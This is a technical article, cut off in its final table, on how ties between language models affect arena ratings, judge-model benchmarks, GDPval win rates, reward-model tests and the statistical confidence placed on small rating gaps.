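Bakshi and colleagues started with a Davidson model in which each language model has its own tendency to tie. Its log loss on held-out votes is about 1.05. They then added six parameters that let related language models tie more often and let voters separate them more sharply. These reduced the loss by 0.00096 per vote on a random sample, or about 0.1%. The tie parameters alone reduced it by 0.00091, so nearly all the improvement came from predicting ties.

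The Davidson tie parameter was 1.40 times as large for two versions of the same language model as for unrelated models. If equally strong unrelated models tie in 35% of votes, two equally strong versions of one model would tie in about 43%. Related pairs still tied more often in most comparisons between pairs with similar score gaps, so the difference isn't only due to related models being close in strength.

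### What happened to the rankings

Ameli and colleagues compared the rankings from all 30 fits using Kendall's correlation, which is based on how many pairs of language models appear in the same order in two rankings. It ranged from 0.96 to 1. At 0.96, two rankings of the 129 models agree on the order of 98% of pairs and disagree on about 165 pairs. The top ranks hardly changed between fits, while lower ranks changed more.

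The rankings divided into groups according to whether the fit included covariance, and the number of tie parameters mattered less. With covariance, the fit divides each score gap by a spread specific to the pair, so two language models with similar strengths and weaknesses can have a small gap and still produce lopsided votes. This changes how many wins a gap implies, which directly affects the scores. Tie parameters mainly account for the ties. In Davidson's model, as the three-model example showed, giving every pair its own tie parameter would make the scores depend only on the decisive votes.

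Bakshi and colleagues' corrections for related models changed the ranking even less. They shifted a language model's score by 2.2 Elo points on average and 8 at most. About 89% of the votes in their data compare unrelated models, which limits the effect of any correction that applies only to related ones.

### Skipping draws in online ratings

Tang and colleagues asked whether a draw should change the ratings at all. They replayed the votes from LMArena (55 text models), SearchArena (13 models that search the web) and VisionArena (17 models that process images) in the order people cast them. A rating system predicted each vote as a win, a loss or a draw from the current ratings, then used the actual result to update them.

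They tried four rating systems: Elo, online Bradley–Terry, Glicko-2 and TrueSkill. Online Bradley–Terry updates ratings much as Elo does. Glicko-2, another chess system, also tracks how uncertain and how volatile each rating is. TrueSkill, which Microsoft researchers designed to match players on Xbox Live, represents each player's skill as a bell curve and assumes a draw when two performances fall within a set margin of each other.

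Each system ran once with all the updates and once without the updates for draws, but it had to predict the draws in both runs. The table shows the share of correct predictions.

| Rating system | SearchArena: all updates | SearchArena: draws skipped | VisionArena: all updates | VisionArena: draws skipped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elo | 43.9% | 45.0% | 42.8% | 45.1% |
| Glicko-2 | 47.0% | 47.9% | 46.9% | 47.0% |
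| Online Bradley–Terry | 46.3% | 47.3% | 47.0% | 47.5% |
| TrueSkill | 46.9% | 46.9% | 47.2% | 47.5% |

Across all three datasets, skipping draws raised accuracy by a relative 3.0% for Elo, 1.1% for Bradley–Terry, 0.7% for Glicko-2 and 0.5% for TrueSkill. At these accuracy levels, a relative 1% is about half a percentage point. Accuracy rose in 11 of the 12 combinations of system and dataset, and 18 of 23 comparisons passed a significance test. All four systems are fairly poor at this task. Always guessing a draw would be right 30–40% of the time.

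Skipping draws also means making fewer updates, which could have explained the gain. To test this, Tang and colleagues skipped the same number of updates at random, whether or not they were draws. Accuracy fell by about 0.1% on average, so the gain came from skipping draws rather than from making fewer updates.

### The draw margin

Elo, Glicko-2 and Bradley–Terry don't predict draws, so Tang and colleagues added a rule. The system calls a draw when the expected scores of the two models differ by no more than a margin $\varepsilon$:

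$$|E_A - E_B| \le \varepsilon$$

They tried margins from 0.05 to 0.45 on the first 5% of each dataset and used the best one for the remaining 95%. A margin of 0.05 means predicting a draw when the ratings are within 17 Elo points, and a margin of 0.45 means within 168.

They chose the margin using the runs that included draw updates and kept it for the runs that skipped them. This was meant to avoid favoring the new treatment, but it makes the comparison harder to interpret because skipping draws spreads the ratings out. In the earlier example with 35% ties, a 100-point lead without draw updates is only 64 points with them. A margin of 0.2 corresponds to 70 points, so the system would predict a win without draw updates and a draw with them. Part of the change in accuracy could therefore come from the system predicting fewer draws. The samples used to choose the margin were also small, with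 about 1,200 battles for SearchArena.

Tang and colleagues tested whether the choice of margin explained the gain by trying every margin and plotting accuracy on draws against accuracy on wins and losses. A wider margin correctly predicts more draws but fewer wins and losses. The ratings computed without draws did better at every point on the curve, so the margin wasn't the cause. If skipping draws had only stretched all the rating gaps by the same factor, a wider margin would have undone the change and the two curves would have coincided. The ratings must therefore have become better at showing which model is stronger or which pairs are close.

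### Why the two results need not conflict

Using a batch fit (a single fit to all the votes), Ameli and colleagues found that modeling ties improves predictions. Tang and colleagues found that ignoring ties improves online ratings, which keep changing as votes arrive.

Counting draws makes the fluctuations of online ratings larger in proportion to the real gap. Take two closely matched language models that meet only each other. Let $d$ be the score gap implied by their decisive votes, $t$ the share of ties, and $K$ the step size in Bradley–Terry units (32 Elo points is about 0.18). For small steps, the recorded lead varies around a long-run average as follows:

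$$\text{Half-wins: average } (1-t)\,d, \text{ standard deviation } \sqrt{K(1-t)}$$

$$\text{Draws skipped: average } d, \text{ standard deviation } \sqrt{K}$$

Counting ties as half-wins multiplies the average lead by $1-t$, where $t$ is the share of ties, but the standard deviation by the larger factor $\sqrt{1-t}$. With a true lead of 50 points, 35% ties and a $K$ of 32, the better model would be ahead about 70% of the time if ties count and 74% if they don't. Counting ties with a $K$ of 21 would also give 74%. Some of the gain that Tang and colleagues report may therefore come from a $K$ that was too large for the version with ties, since they describe tuning the margin but not $K$.

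This explanation fits two other results. Skipping random votes changes neither the average lead nor the standard deviation, and it had almost no effect on accuracy. The gain was largest for Elo, whose step size is constant, and smallest for Glicko-2 and TrueSkill, which take smaller steps as their ratings become more certain. A batch fit has no step size, so it doesn't have this problem. Arena now uses a batch fit, so the experiment is weak evidence against its half-win rule.

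The two studies also score predictions differently. Tang and colleagues count a prediction as right or wrong, and under the Rao–Kupper model a draw can be the most likely outcome only if equally strong models tie more than a third of the time. So even a perfect tie model would never predict a draw for a pair that ties in 22% of its votes, and its accuracy on that pair would be no better than that of a model that ignored ties. Under measures such as log loss, it would score better for giving a draw a 22% probability than for giving it 10%.

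Tang and colleagues keep draws out of the ratings and use a separate margin to predict them. A Davidson model with many tie parameters is similar in that its scores also depend largely on the decisive votes.

### Easy prompts and close models

Tang and colleagues suspected that a draw usually means the prompt was easy, since almost any language model can answer an easy question. They sampled 3,000 LMArena battles and had GPT-4.1 rate each prompt from 0 to 5 for difficulty and for subjectivity. A request to convert 68 degrees Fahrenheit to Celsius would probably score 0 on both scales. Draws were 1.37 times as likely as usual on prompts rated 0 for difficulty and 1.35 times as likely on those rated 0 for subjectivity. If the usual draw rate is 35%, the rate on these prompts would be about 47% to 48%.

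The other ratings made no clear difference, except that prompts with a subjectivity of 5 produced fewer draws. Difficulty therefore matters mostly at the easy end of the scale. Unless a large share of prompts scored 0, most draws must come from prompts that aren't unusually easy. A language model assigned the ratings, and the voters may have found different prompts difficult.

Tang and colleagues sorted all 106,000 battles by the gap between the two models' ratings and found that the draw rate was nearly constant except in the tenth with the largest gaps, where it was 4–11% lower. Tie models predict roughly this pattern when gaps are small. In a Rao–Kupper model where equally rated models tie 35% of the time, a 100-point gap lowers the rate to 33%, and a 200-point gap lowers it to 26%. The result therefore need not contradict Lee's finding that tie rates fall clearly as one model's advantage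 grows.

Lee also used different data, comparing well-sampled pairs of models, while Tang and colleagues used ratings and individual battles. Errors in the ratings would weaken any link between the rating gap and the draw rate. Tang and colleagues' draws probably also include both-bad votes, which may depend on the gap in a different way. So how close two models are in strength probably affects ties, but too weakly to explain why a particular vote was a tie.

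### A model with prompt difficulty

Item response theory, which psychologists developed for scoring tests, makes precise the idea that easy prompts cause ties. *Ranking Reasoning LLMs under Test-Time Scaling* (2026), which studies benchmarks where language models attempt each question several times, describes the theory as a way to connect a model's ability with a question's difficulty. In the Rasch model, the simplest form of the theory, a language model with ability $a$ answers a question of difficulty $\delta$ correctly with probability $\sigma(a - \delta)$.

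We can apply this to an arena by assuming that a voter prefers the correct answer when only one is correct and otherwise sees no difference. The table shows the outcomes when A's ability is 1 and B's is 0.

| Difficulty | A wins | B wins | Both right | Both wrong | A's lead with half-wins |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −3 (easy) | 4.7% | 1.7% | 93.5% | 0.1% | 10 points |
| 0.5 (medium) | 38.7% | 14.3% | 23.5% | 23.5% | 87 points |
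| 4 (hard) | 4.7% | 1.7% | 0.1% | 93.5% | 10 points |

Easy prompts produce ties between good answers, and hard prompts produce cases that an arena voter would probably call "both are bad". The ratio of A's wins to B's wins is the same in every row, because the difficulty cancels:

$$\frac{\sigma(a_A - \delta)\,\big[1 - \sigma(a_B - \delta)\big]}{\big[1 - \sigma(a_A - \delta)\big]\,\sigma(a_B - \delta)} = e^{a_A - a_B}$$

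Discarding ties therefore gives the true difference in ability, 174 Elo points, on any mix of prompts. If ties count as half-wins, the lead depends on how many easy and hard prompts visitors write. This is the best theoretical case for discarding ties, but it assumes that voters care only about correctness. If voters also have preferences between two correct answers, such as for one that shows the formula, a tie is evidence that neither model has an advantage in style, and discarding it loses that evidence. The argument also fails if one model is better at mathematics and the other at writing, because a single ability score can't describe either of them.

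Recent work on how rankings vary between prompts doesn't yet treat ties this way. *Capturing LLM Capabilities via Evidence-Calibrated Query Clustering* (2026) judges a ranking on each query by how well its Bradley–Terry scores predict the preferences recorded for that query, but it allows only wins and losses. A query on which every language model gives the same correct answer would produce only ties, so it would give this method no information. The closest thing to an arena model with prompt difficulty is still Frick and colleagues' 2025 version of Rao–Kupper, in which the tie threshold varies with the prompt.

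Bakshi and colleagues' results suggest that a complete model would also need to account for the answers. Across pairs of language models, the tie rate correlated with similarity in wording at 0.36 to 0.43. Easy questions with one right answer tend to produce similar wording, so difficulty and similarity probably overlap, and the published analyses don't separate them.

### Choosing prompts that tie less often

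A developer who pays for human comparisons could try to avoid prompts that are likely to end in ties. Boubdir, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *Which Prompts Make The Difference?*, tested a way to find such prompts before anyone votes. One of their example prompts asks for a sentence using the words "kitchen", "sit" and "table". One model wrote about a man sitting at a table in a kitchen, and the other wrote about the kitchen sitting at the table, so the choice was easy. A similar prompt about a swimsuit and a pool produced two sensible sentences and a tie.

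The method takes the probability that each model gave to each word fragment of its own answer, measures how much the two lists of probabilities differ position by position, and shows annotators the prompts with the largest differences first. Boubdir and colleagues measured the difference with KL divergence and cross-entropy. Both compare how confident the models were at each position rather than what they wrote, so two different answers written with equal confidence can get a low difference score.

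They sampled 100 prompts from each of five sources and collected judgments from up to ten annotators per comparison. They also counted a comparison as a tie when the annotators split almost evenly. The table shows how the number of ties changed when annotators judged only the top fifth of the prompts instead of a random fifth.

| Models compared | Ranked by KL divergence | Ranked by cross-entropy |
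|---|---|---|
| Flan-T5, 11 billion against 3 billion parameters | −54.6% | −51.2% |
| Dolly 2, 12 billion against 7 billion parameters | −22.4% | −6.8% |
| Flan-T5 11 billion against Dolly 2 12 billion | +1.4% | −9.9% |

The method worked well for one pair from the same family, less well for the other, and hardly at all between families. Boubdir and colleagues explain that models from different families already tie less often, which leaves less to gain. They also argue that developers mostly compare versions of one model, where the method helps most. The models tested are small and old by current standards, and the method needs both models' probabilities, which many companies don't publish.

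Boubdir and colleagues also found that the selected prompts put each pair of models in the right order with 20–30% of the data, while randomly chosen prompts often reversed it. For the two Dolly models, however, the one they treat as better leads by less than six Elo points, with 51% of the votes, so the selected prompts could easily have produced the right order by luck.

Choosing prompts this way also changes what the ratings measure. If a model wins 60% of the decisive votes and 30% of all votes are ties, it leads by 49 points under the half-win rule. If prompt selection cuts ties to 15%, the lead grows to about 60 points, although neither model has changed. Discarding ties would give a 70-point lead in both cases, provided the selected prompts split the decisive votes the same way. Boubdir and colleagues warn that their prompt ranking may under-represent prompts on which the models perform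 consistently, and they recommend using it to decide which prompts annotators should judge first, not which to leave out.

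## How do ties change the win rates reported by judge models and expert graders?

In the earlier example of 40 votes for model A, 30 for model B and 30 ties, a report could truthfully give any of four win rates for A, from 40% to 70%, depending on how it counts the ties.

| Figure | Calculation for A | A | B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wins | 40/100 | 40% | 30% |
| Share of decisive votes | 40/70 | 57% | 43% |
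| Half-wins | (40 + 15)/100 | 55% | 45% |
| Wins or ties | (40 + 30)/100 | 70% | 60% |

The last row adds up to 130% because each tie counts in full for both sides. B lost the comparison, but its developer could say that B "won or tied" 60% of the time.

The wins-or-ties figure equals 100% minus the opponent's wins, so A's 70% depends only on how often B won. With 29 wins for A, 31 for B and 40 ties, A would score 69% by this measure despite winning less often than B. The half-win score and the share of decisive votes don't have this problem, since each is above 50% exactly when A wins more often than B.

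### GDPval and "wins or ties"

The choice of figure has had the most public effect in GDPval, OpenAI's benchmark of professional work. Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025) recruited professionals from 44 occupations, with 14 years of experience on average, to write tasks based on their own jobs. Many tasks require a document, spreadsheet or slide deck, and a typical one takes a professional about seven hours. For a public set of 220 tasks, other experts in the same occupation compared a model's work with a professional's, without labels showing which was which. Each comparison took more than an hour on average. Each model attempted every task three times and three experts graded each attempt, making 1,980 comparisons per model.

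Claude Opus 4.1 did best in the original paper. The experts rated 47.6% of its deliverables as better than or as good as the professional's, and Patwardhan and colleagues describe such models as beginning to approach parity with the experts. But if any comparisons end in a tie, parity on this measure is above 50%. With 20% ties, for example, two equally good sides would each win 40% of comparisons and report 60% wins or ties. The experts preferred the professional's work in the other 52.4% of comparisons, so the model was behind however many ties there were.

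Later models scored much higher. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5.2* reports that GPT-5.2 Thinking won or tied 70.9% of comparisons, up from 38.8% for GPT-5, and describes it as outperforming industry professionals at well-specified tasks. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5.5* reports 84.9% for GPT-5.5.

These headline figures combine wins and ties. Still, they show how often the professional won outright, and from that a reader can work out how many ties it would take to erase the model's lead. Write $H$ for the headline figure and $t$ for the share of ties, both as fractions. The model wins $H - t$ of the comparisons and loses $1 - H$, so it is ahead only if

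$$t < 2H - 1$$

| Model | Wins or ties | Professional wins outright | Model is ahead if ties are below |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 38.8% | 61.2% | never ahead |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 47.6% | 52.4% | never ahead |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 67.3% | 32.7% | 34.6% |
| GPT-5.2 Thinking | 70.9% | 29.1% | 41.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 80.3% | 19.7% | 60.6% |
| GPT-5.4 | 83.0% | 17.0% | 66.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 84.9% | 15.1% | 69.8% |

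The newest models in the table would still beat the professionals at almost any plausible tie rate, but the size of their lead is less certain. If a fifth of GPT-5.2's comparisons were ties, it would still have a clear lead, with 50.9% outright wins to the professional's 29.1%, but it would be winning about half the time rather than seven times in ten. A tie rate of 35%, which some arena datasets reach when they count both-bad votes as ties, would remove Gemini 3.1 Pro's lead.

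Small improvements in the combined rate of wins and ties are harder to interpret. The rate rose by 1.9 points from GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.5, so professionals won outright slightly less often against the newer model. The model may have won more often, or some losses may only have become ties. The rate also has little room left to rise. A future model that only turned ties into wins would be better than GPT-5.5 but score no higher.

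### When counting ties as successes makes sense

"Wins or ties" is a good measure of how often a model's work could replace a professional's, because nobody needs to redo work that is as good as their own. Patwardhan and colleagues estimate the time saved when a professional tries the model once, reviews the result and does the task by hand if it isn't good enough:

$$\text{expected time} = M + R + (1 - w)\,T$$

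Here $M$ is the model's working time, $R$ is the review time, $T$ is the time the professional would need alone, and $w$ is the chance that the model's work is good enough. On average, $T$ is 404 minutes and $R$ is 109 minutes. For GPT-5, $M$ is about 4.5 minutes and $w$ is 39.0%, so the expected time is 360 minutes, which makes the professional 1.12 times as fast as when working alone.

Patwardhan and colleagues define $w$ as how often graders rate the model's work better than the professional's, which would exclude ties. But the 39.0% they use for GPT-5 is almost identical to the 38.8% that OpenAI later reported as wins or ties, so their figure very probably includes ties.

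The treatment of ties would matter more for a stronger model. With GPT-5.2's combined win and tie rate of 70.9% and the same working and review times, the professional would be 1.75 times as fast. If a fifth of the comparisons were ties and only clear wins counted as good enough, the professional would be 1.30 times as fast.

Even the wins-or-ties figure may understate how much of the work is usable. Patwardhan and colleagues asked other experts to review GPT-5 deliverables that had lost. The experts rated about 29% of them bad or catastrophic and 23% better than the professional's version. Nearly half were acceptable but weaker than the professional's, and a professional in a hurry might well use those.

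Artificial Analysis' *GDPval-AA v2.1 Leaderboard* compares models with each other on such tasks, instead of with humans, and rates them in Elo points, with DeepSeek V4.1 Flash fixed at 1,600. Claude Opus 5.5 leads with 1,866, just ahead of Muse Wonder Full at 1,857 and Kimi K3.1 Pro at 1,856. A lead of 266 points over DeepSeek means an expected score of 82%. If ties count as half-wins, that could mean 82 wins and 18 losses in 100 comparisons, or 64 wins, 36 ties and no losses. Both records would produce the same rating, even though a model with the second would look far more reliable to a user.

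### How judge models produce ties

Expert grading is slow and expensive, so most benchmarks use a judge model. The simplest way to let the judge declare a tie is to offer that option in the prompt. *FLOORA* (2026), a paper on a model that designs floor plans, has a judge compare two rendered plans and answer that A wins, B wins or the two tie. It reports the rates of wins, losses and ties separately, so readers can calculate all four headline figures.

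Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023), in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, used this option and two other sources of ties. When their judge scored each answer separately out of 10, equal scores counted as a tie. In pairwise comparisons, they showed the judge every pair twice, with the answers in opposite orders. An answer won only if the judge preferred it both times. If the verdict flipped, they recorded a tie.

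That last rule exists because judges favor one position. Zheng and colleagues had GPT-3.5 answer each question twice, to get very similar answers, and showed the pairs to three judges. Claude-v1 favored whichever answer came first in 75% of cases, and GPT-3.5 did so in 50%. GPT-4 favored the first answer in 30% of cases and the second in 5%. The rule would turn all of these cases into ties, which is sensible for answers this similar, but such a tie means only that the judge had no stable preference. When the two answers were identical, the judges always called a tie.

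Zheng and colleagues also describe a method that needs fewer judge calls because it shows each pair only once, in a random order. If a judge always picks the first answer, the swap rule makes every comparison a tie, so each model scores 50% when ties count as half-wins and 100% when the score is the share of wins or ties. With random orders, each model wins about half the comparisons and there are no ties, so both figures are about 50%.

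More recent judges still flip their verdicts when the responses swap places. *Judging the Judges* (2026) tested several of them on 400 MT-Bench pairs and distinguished position bias from position sensitivity. A judge has a position bias if it favors one side on average, and it is position-sensitive if its verdicts change with the order, even when the changes go equally in both directions. The bias was negligible on controlled pairs (at most 0.04), but sensitivity was common enough to produce many ties. Claude tied in 32.8% of the pairs with a plain swap, but in only 12.5% with a strategy that used a stronger prompt and the same rule for flips.

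A difference in tie rates between judge models and expert graders affects the reported win rates even when the compared models are the same and one of them wins, say, 60% of the decisive verdicts from both.

| Prompting strategy | Ties | Wins | Half-wins | Wins or ties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain swap | 32.8% | 40.3% | 56.7% | 73.1% |
| Swap with a stronger prompt | 12.5% | 52.5% | 58.8% | 65.0% |

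The less decisive judge gives the model a wins-or-ties rate eight points higher and a win rate twelve points lower, so comparing two benchmarks requires knowing how each judge decides when to call a tie. The half-win score differs by only two points between these judges, and the model's share of wins among decisive verdicts is the same.

A panel of judges can report a tie even when few of its members chose one. *LLMAdBench* (2026), a benchmark on advertising in chatbot answers, has eight judge models each choose A, B or a tie, and takes the most common verdict. If the top two verdicts are equally common, the result is a tie. Three votes for A, three for B and two for a tie would therefore produce a tie, although six of the eight judges had a preference.

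### The rules of three judge-model benchmarks

AlpacaEval 2 requires the judge to choose one of two answers, with no option for a tie. A model's win rate is the average probability the judge gave to its answers, rather than the share of times the judge chose them. If the judge gives A a 90% chance on 40 prompts, 10% on 30 and 50% on the other 30, A's win rate is 54%. This is close to the 55% A would get from 40 wins, 30 losses and 30 ties counted as half-wins. The length-controlled version estimates what the win rate would be if both answers were equally long.

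Arena-Hard's judge can decide that either answer is much better, that either is slightly better, or that they tie. The judge compares each pair of answers in both orders, and the benchmark keeps both verdicts. A strong preference counts as three wins, a slight one as one win, and a tie as half a win for each side. The benchmark fits a Bradley–Terry model to the results and reports each model's predicted win rate against a fixed opponent.

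The extra weight makes ties matter less. Suppose half of A's 40 wins in the opening example are strong and all of B's 30 wins are slight. A then has 95 points (60 from strong wins, 20 from slight wins and 15 from ties) and B has 45. A's win rate would be 68%, compared with 55% if strong wins had no extra weight.

WildBench, which uses difficult requests from real users, has the same five verdicts. It scores them 1, 0.5, 0, −0.5 and −1, and reports the average multiplied by 100. *WildBench* (2024) compares models with three opponents of different strength, because a single opponent may be too strong or too weak to separate them. GPT-4o scored 1.5 against GPT-4 Turbo, 46.3 against Claude 3 Haiku and 59.3 against Llama 2 70B. A score near zero, such as 1.5, means that wins and losses nearly balance, but it could come from mostly ties or from similar numbers of strong wins and strong losses.

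Because judge models tend to favor long answers, WildBench can also turn a slight preference into a tie if the preferred answer is longer than the other by more than a set number of characters. Leaderboard users can change this limit. WildBench keeps strong preferences regardless of the length difference.

Counting slight preferences for much longer answers as ties can reverse a result. Suppose A has 40 wins, 30 losses and 30 ties against B. If 15 of A's wins are slight preferences for much longer answers, and B's wins don't depend on length, the rule leaves A with 25 wins, 30 losses and 45 ties. A's score, with each tie counted as half a win, drops from 55% to 47.5%, and B takes the lead. But A's wins-or-ties figure stays at 70%, because it counts wins and ties equally. A developer who reports that figure gets no benefit from removing length bias that favors its own model, and readers can't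 tell from the figure whether anyone removed it.

### Agreement with people, with and without ties

Benchmarks justify using a judge model by reporting how often it agrees with people, and that rate also depends on how they count ties. Zheng and colleagues calculated it in two ways. The first allowed three outcomes and counted a verdict as a tie if it flipped when the answers were shown in the opposite order, so a judge that guessed at random would agree a third of the time. The second kept only comparisons in which both the judge and the person picked a winner, so guessing would give 50%.

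| Comparison | Ties kept | Ties dropped | Votes left after dropping ties |
|---|---|---|---|
| MT-Bench: GPT-4 and people | 66% | 85% | 859 of 1,343 |
| MT-Bench: two people | 63% | 81% | 479 of 721 |
| Arena: GPT-4 and people | 64% | 87% | 1,944 of 3,066 |
| Arena: GPT-3.5 and people | 54% | 83% | 1,567 of 3,061 |
| Arena: Claude and people | 53% | 84% | 1,475 of 3,062 |

The MT-Bench rows cover the first question in each conversation, and most of the human judges there were graduate students. The paper's widely repeated claim that GPT-4 agrees with people more than 80% of the time, as often as people agree with one another, comes from the column without ties. When ties are included, GPT-4 still agrees with people as often as they agree with one another, but less than 80% of the time.

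Dropping ties also hid most of the difference between the judges. GPT-4's agreement with the Arena votes was 11 points higher than Claude's with ties included and 3 points higher without them. Claude named a winner less often, so dropping ties removed more of its comparisons. A judge that named a winner only in the easiest cases could reach very high agreement this way.

Judges agree on ties much less often than on winners, whether the judges are models or people. In the published figures with ties kept, GPT-4 and the Arena voters gave the same verdict in about 1,960 of 3,066 comparisons, picking the same winner in about 1,690 and both calling a tie in roughly 270. At least one side called a tie in 1,122 comparisons, so both did in only about a quarter of those. People agreed with one another on ties only slightly more often, at 27% on the first MT-Bench question.

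Patwardhan and colleagues measure agreement on GDPval in a third way. They score a win for the model as 1, a tie as 0.5 and a loss as 0, then subtract the difference between the two graders' scores from 1. A tie against a win therefore counts as half an agreement. This rule would give about 78% agreement for GPT-4's Arena verdicts, compared with 64% and 87% under the other two measures.

On GDPval's scale, which gives half credit when only one of two graders calls a tie, an automated grader based on GPT-5 agreed with the experts 65.7% of the time, and the experts agreed with one another 70.8% of the time. The five-point gap is larger than it looks, because a grader that always answered "tie" would score 60% if experts called ties in 20% of comparisons. Agreement was highest for the weakest models, which Patwardhan and colleagues attribute to weak work being easier to tell apart from a professional's.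 But a grader that always sided with the professional would also score at least 87% on GPT-4o's work, because GPT-4o won or tied only about 12.5% of its comparisons.

Studies of newer judges report similar problems. In *Judging the Judges*, the swap rule, which turns a flipped verdict into a tie, raised agreement with people by 4.7 points for Gemini Flash, a gain chance would rarely produce. The gains for Gemini Pro, GPT-4o and Llama were between 0.7 and 3.0 points and could have been due to chance. The rule helps most when a judge flips often, because a tie is then a better guess than either of its two answers.

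In *LLMAdBench*, people could also choose a tie, so the judges had to match one of three labels. The panel of eight judges scored 47.9 and 50.4 on two measures of how well it matched the human labels. A single Qwen3 8B judge that the researchers trained on human preferences scored 50.5 and 55.8. These scores are well below the 85% that Zheng and colleagues reported without ties, but not far from the figures that include ties. Advertising in answers is a different and perhaps harder subject, so the comparison is weak evidence of whether judges have improved.

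*From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026), a study of sycophancy, compares judge models with one another rather than with people. Three judges, including Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude 4.5 Sonnet, decided which of two answers was more validating, or neither, for 14,201 pairs. Each called a tie in 40–46% of the pairs. The study measures their agreement with Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance:

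$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the observed agreement, and $p_e$ is the agreement expected if each judge gave its verdicts at random in their usual proportions. Kappa was between 0.29 and 0.41, and disagreement about ties accounts for much of the gap between these values and 1, which would be perfect agreement.

Judges can have a low kappa even if they never prefer opposite answers. Suppose one judge calls a tie in 45% of pairs and another in 5%, and both split their remaining verdicts evenly between A and B. At best, they give the same verdict 60% of the time, and kappa is then 0.44. They would rank models in the same order and differ only in how large a difference they need before naming a winner. A benchmark that reports agreement should also report each judge's tie rate and how often two judges pick opposite winners.

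### Testing a reward model on ties

The Ties subset of *RewardBench 2* tests whether a reward model treats equally correct answers alike while still separating them from wrong ones. The researchers wrote its 102 prompts by hand with some help from AI models. One prompt, which asks for a color of the rainbow, has seven correct answers and any number of wrong ones.

The score combines the two tests described earlier, one on the order of the answers and one on the size of the gap. With $C$ for the correct answers and $W$ for the wrong ones, they are

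$$\min_C r > \max_W r, \qquad \min_C r - \max_W r > \max_C r - \min_C r$$

If a reward model gives "red" 6, "green" 5.5 and "brown" 2, the gap between the correct and incorrect answers is 3.5 and the spread among the correct ones is 0.5, so it passes both tests. A model that gave all three answers the same score would fail both. This makes the subset harder to game than an agreement figure, which may rise when a grader calls everything a tie.

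The subset measures whether two answers are equally correct, which isn't quite what people mean by a tie, since a voter may still prefer one correct answer to another.

The published results cover models available by mid-2025. The table's last column averages the other five subsets, which test skills such as mathematics, factual accuracy and safety.

| Model | Ties | Average of all six | Average without Ties |
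|---|---|---|---|
| LMUnit, Llama 3.1 70B | 90.6 | 80.5 | 78.5 |
| *RewardBench 2* reward model, Llama 3.1 70B | 88.3 | 76.1 | 73.6 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 83.7 | 76.5 | 75.0 |
| Skywork Reward V2, Llama 3.1 8B | 81.2 | 84.1 | 84.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 81.1 | 79.5 | 79.2 |
| Skywork Reward V2, Qwen3 4B | 67.4 | 75.5 | 77.1 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 67.2 | 75.4 | 77.0 |

Skywork's 8B model has the best average, but at least eight models in the published results score higher on ties. A model that separates good answers from bad ones well may therefore still exaggerate the differences among good answers.

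Reward models don't need a special tie loss to do well. The second model in the table uses an ordinary Bradley–Terry loss, and its training data seem to matter a great deal. *RewardBench 2* reports results for smaller reward models based on Qwen 2.5 7B and trained on two collections of preferences. The best one scored 62.4 on ties with the first collection, 56.0 with the second and 87.6 with both. With Llama 3.1 8B, the gain from using both was smaller, from about 70 to 76.4. None of these runs isolates the effect of tie labels.

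Training too hard appears to lower a reward model's score on ties. With a learning rate of $3 \times 10^{-6}$, the score rose from 51.7 after one pass through the data to 58.2 after three. With a learning rate of $2 \times 10^{-5}$, it fell from 40.3 to 31.1. That drop would fit a loss that keeps pushing scores apart, even for equally good answers, but the model's average across all subsets also fell, so the drop wasn't limited to ties.

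Language models can judge the test's answers by rating each one from 1 to 10. They tend to give several answers the same rating, which lowers their scores on the other subsets, where only one answer is correct and a shared top rating earns partial credit. Equal ratings should help on the Ties subset, because giving all the correct answers the same rating makes the spread between them zero. But Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 67.2 on that subset, so equal ratings aren't enough by themselves.

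The researchers found that reward models' scores on ties correlated only weakly with how useful the models were for picking the best of 16 answers. They note that none of their downstream tests measured the ability to treat equally good answers alike. Picking the best of several answers to a mathematics problem doesn't require treating two correct ones alike. This ability should matter more in training, where the model being trained can earn reward by drifting toward one style of correct answer.

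Each of the six subsets has equal weight in the overall average, so a prompt in the Ties subset counts nearly five times as much as one in the largest subset, which has 495 prompts. Leaving out the Ties subset can change a ranking. In the table above, Claude Opus 4 is about one point ahead of Claude 3.7 Sonnet with the subset and two points behind without it. *Beyond Rubrics* (2026), which develops evaluation instructions for judge models, excludes the subset because it doesn't fit the paper's test format, reducing the benchmark from 1,865 prompts to 1,763.

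## How much confidence do small differences deserve?

Small differences deserve little confidence, and the way ties are handled hardly changes this. In the example of 40 wins for A, 30 for B and 30 ties, A leads by 35 to 50 Elo points depending on the rule, but under every rule that lead is only about 1.2 times its standard error. There is more reason for caution on public leaderboards, because they compare many models, a few points often separate the top ones, and a small number of votes can change their order.

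### The uncertainty of one gap

The standard error estimates how far the gap would typically move if another 100 similar people voted. A gap is conventionally called statistically significant if it is at least 1.96 standard errors from zero, because two equal models would produce a gap that large only 5% of the time.

Discarding the ties leaves 40 wins and 30 losses, and the standard error of the log-odds is

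$$\sqrt{\frac{1}{40} + \frac{1}{30}} = 0.242$$

A record of 40 wins to 30 gives a log-odds gap of 0.288, which is 1.19 times its standard error. A fair coin tossed 70 times would split at least this unevenly about 28% of the time.

Under the half-win rule, A's average score is 0.55. If these were 100 ordinary votes, each with a winner, the standard error would be

$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{100 \times 0.55 \times 0.45}} = 0.201$$

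This equals the gap, so the ratio is 1.00. But the formula overstates the uncertainty because it assumes that every vote scores 1 or 0, while a tie scores 0.5, which is much closer to the average of 0.55.

The sandwich estimate measures the spread from the votes themselves. Write $h_i$ for A's score in vote $i$ (1, 0.5 or 0), $p$ for the average and $n$ for the number of votes. Then

$$\frac{\sqrt{\sum_i (h_i - p)^2}}{n\,p(1-p)} = \frac{\sqrt{8.1 + 9.075 + 0.075}}{24.75} = 0.168$$

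The three terms under the square root come from the wins, losses and ties. Thirty ties add almost nothing to the uncertainty, and the ratio rises to 1.20.

| Treatment | Gap | Standard error | Ratio | Lead in Elo points, with 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Discard ties, or Davidson | 0.288 | 0.242 | 1.19 | 50 ± 82 |
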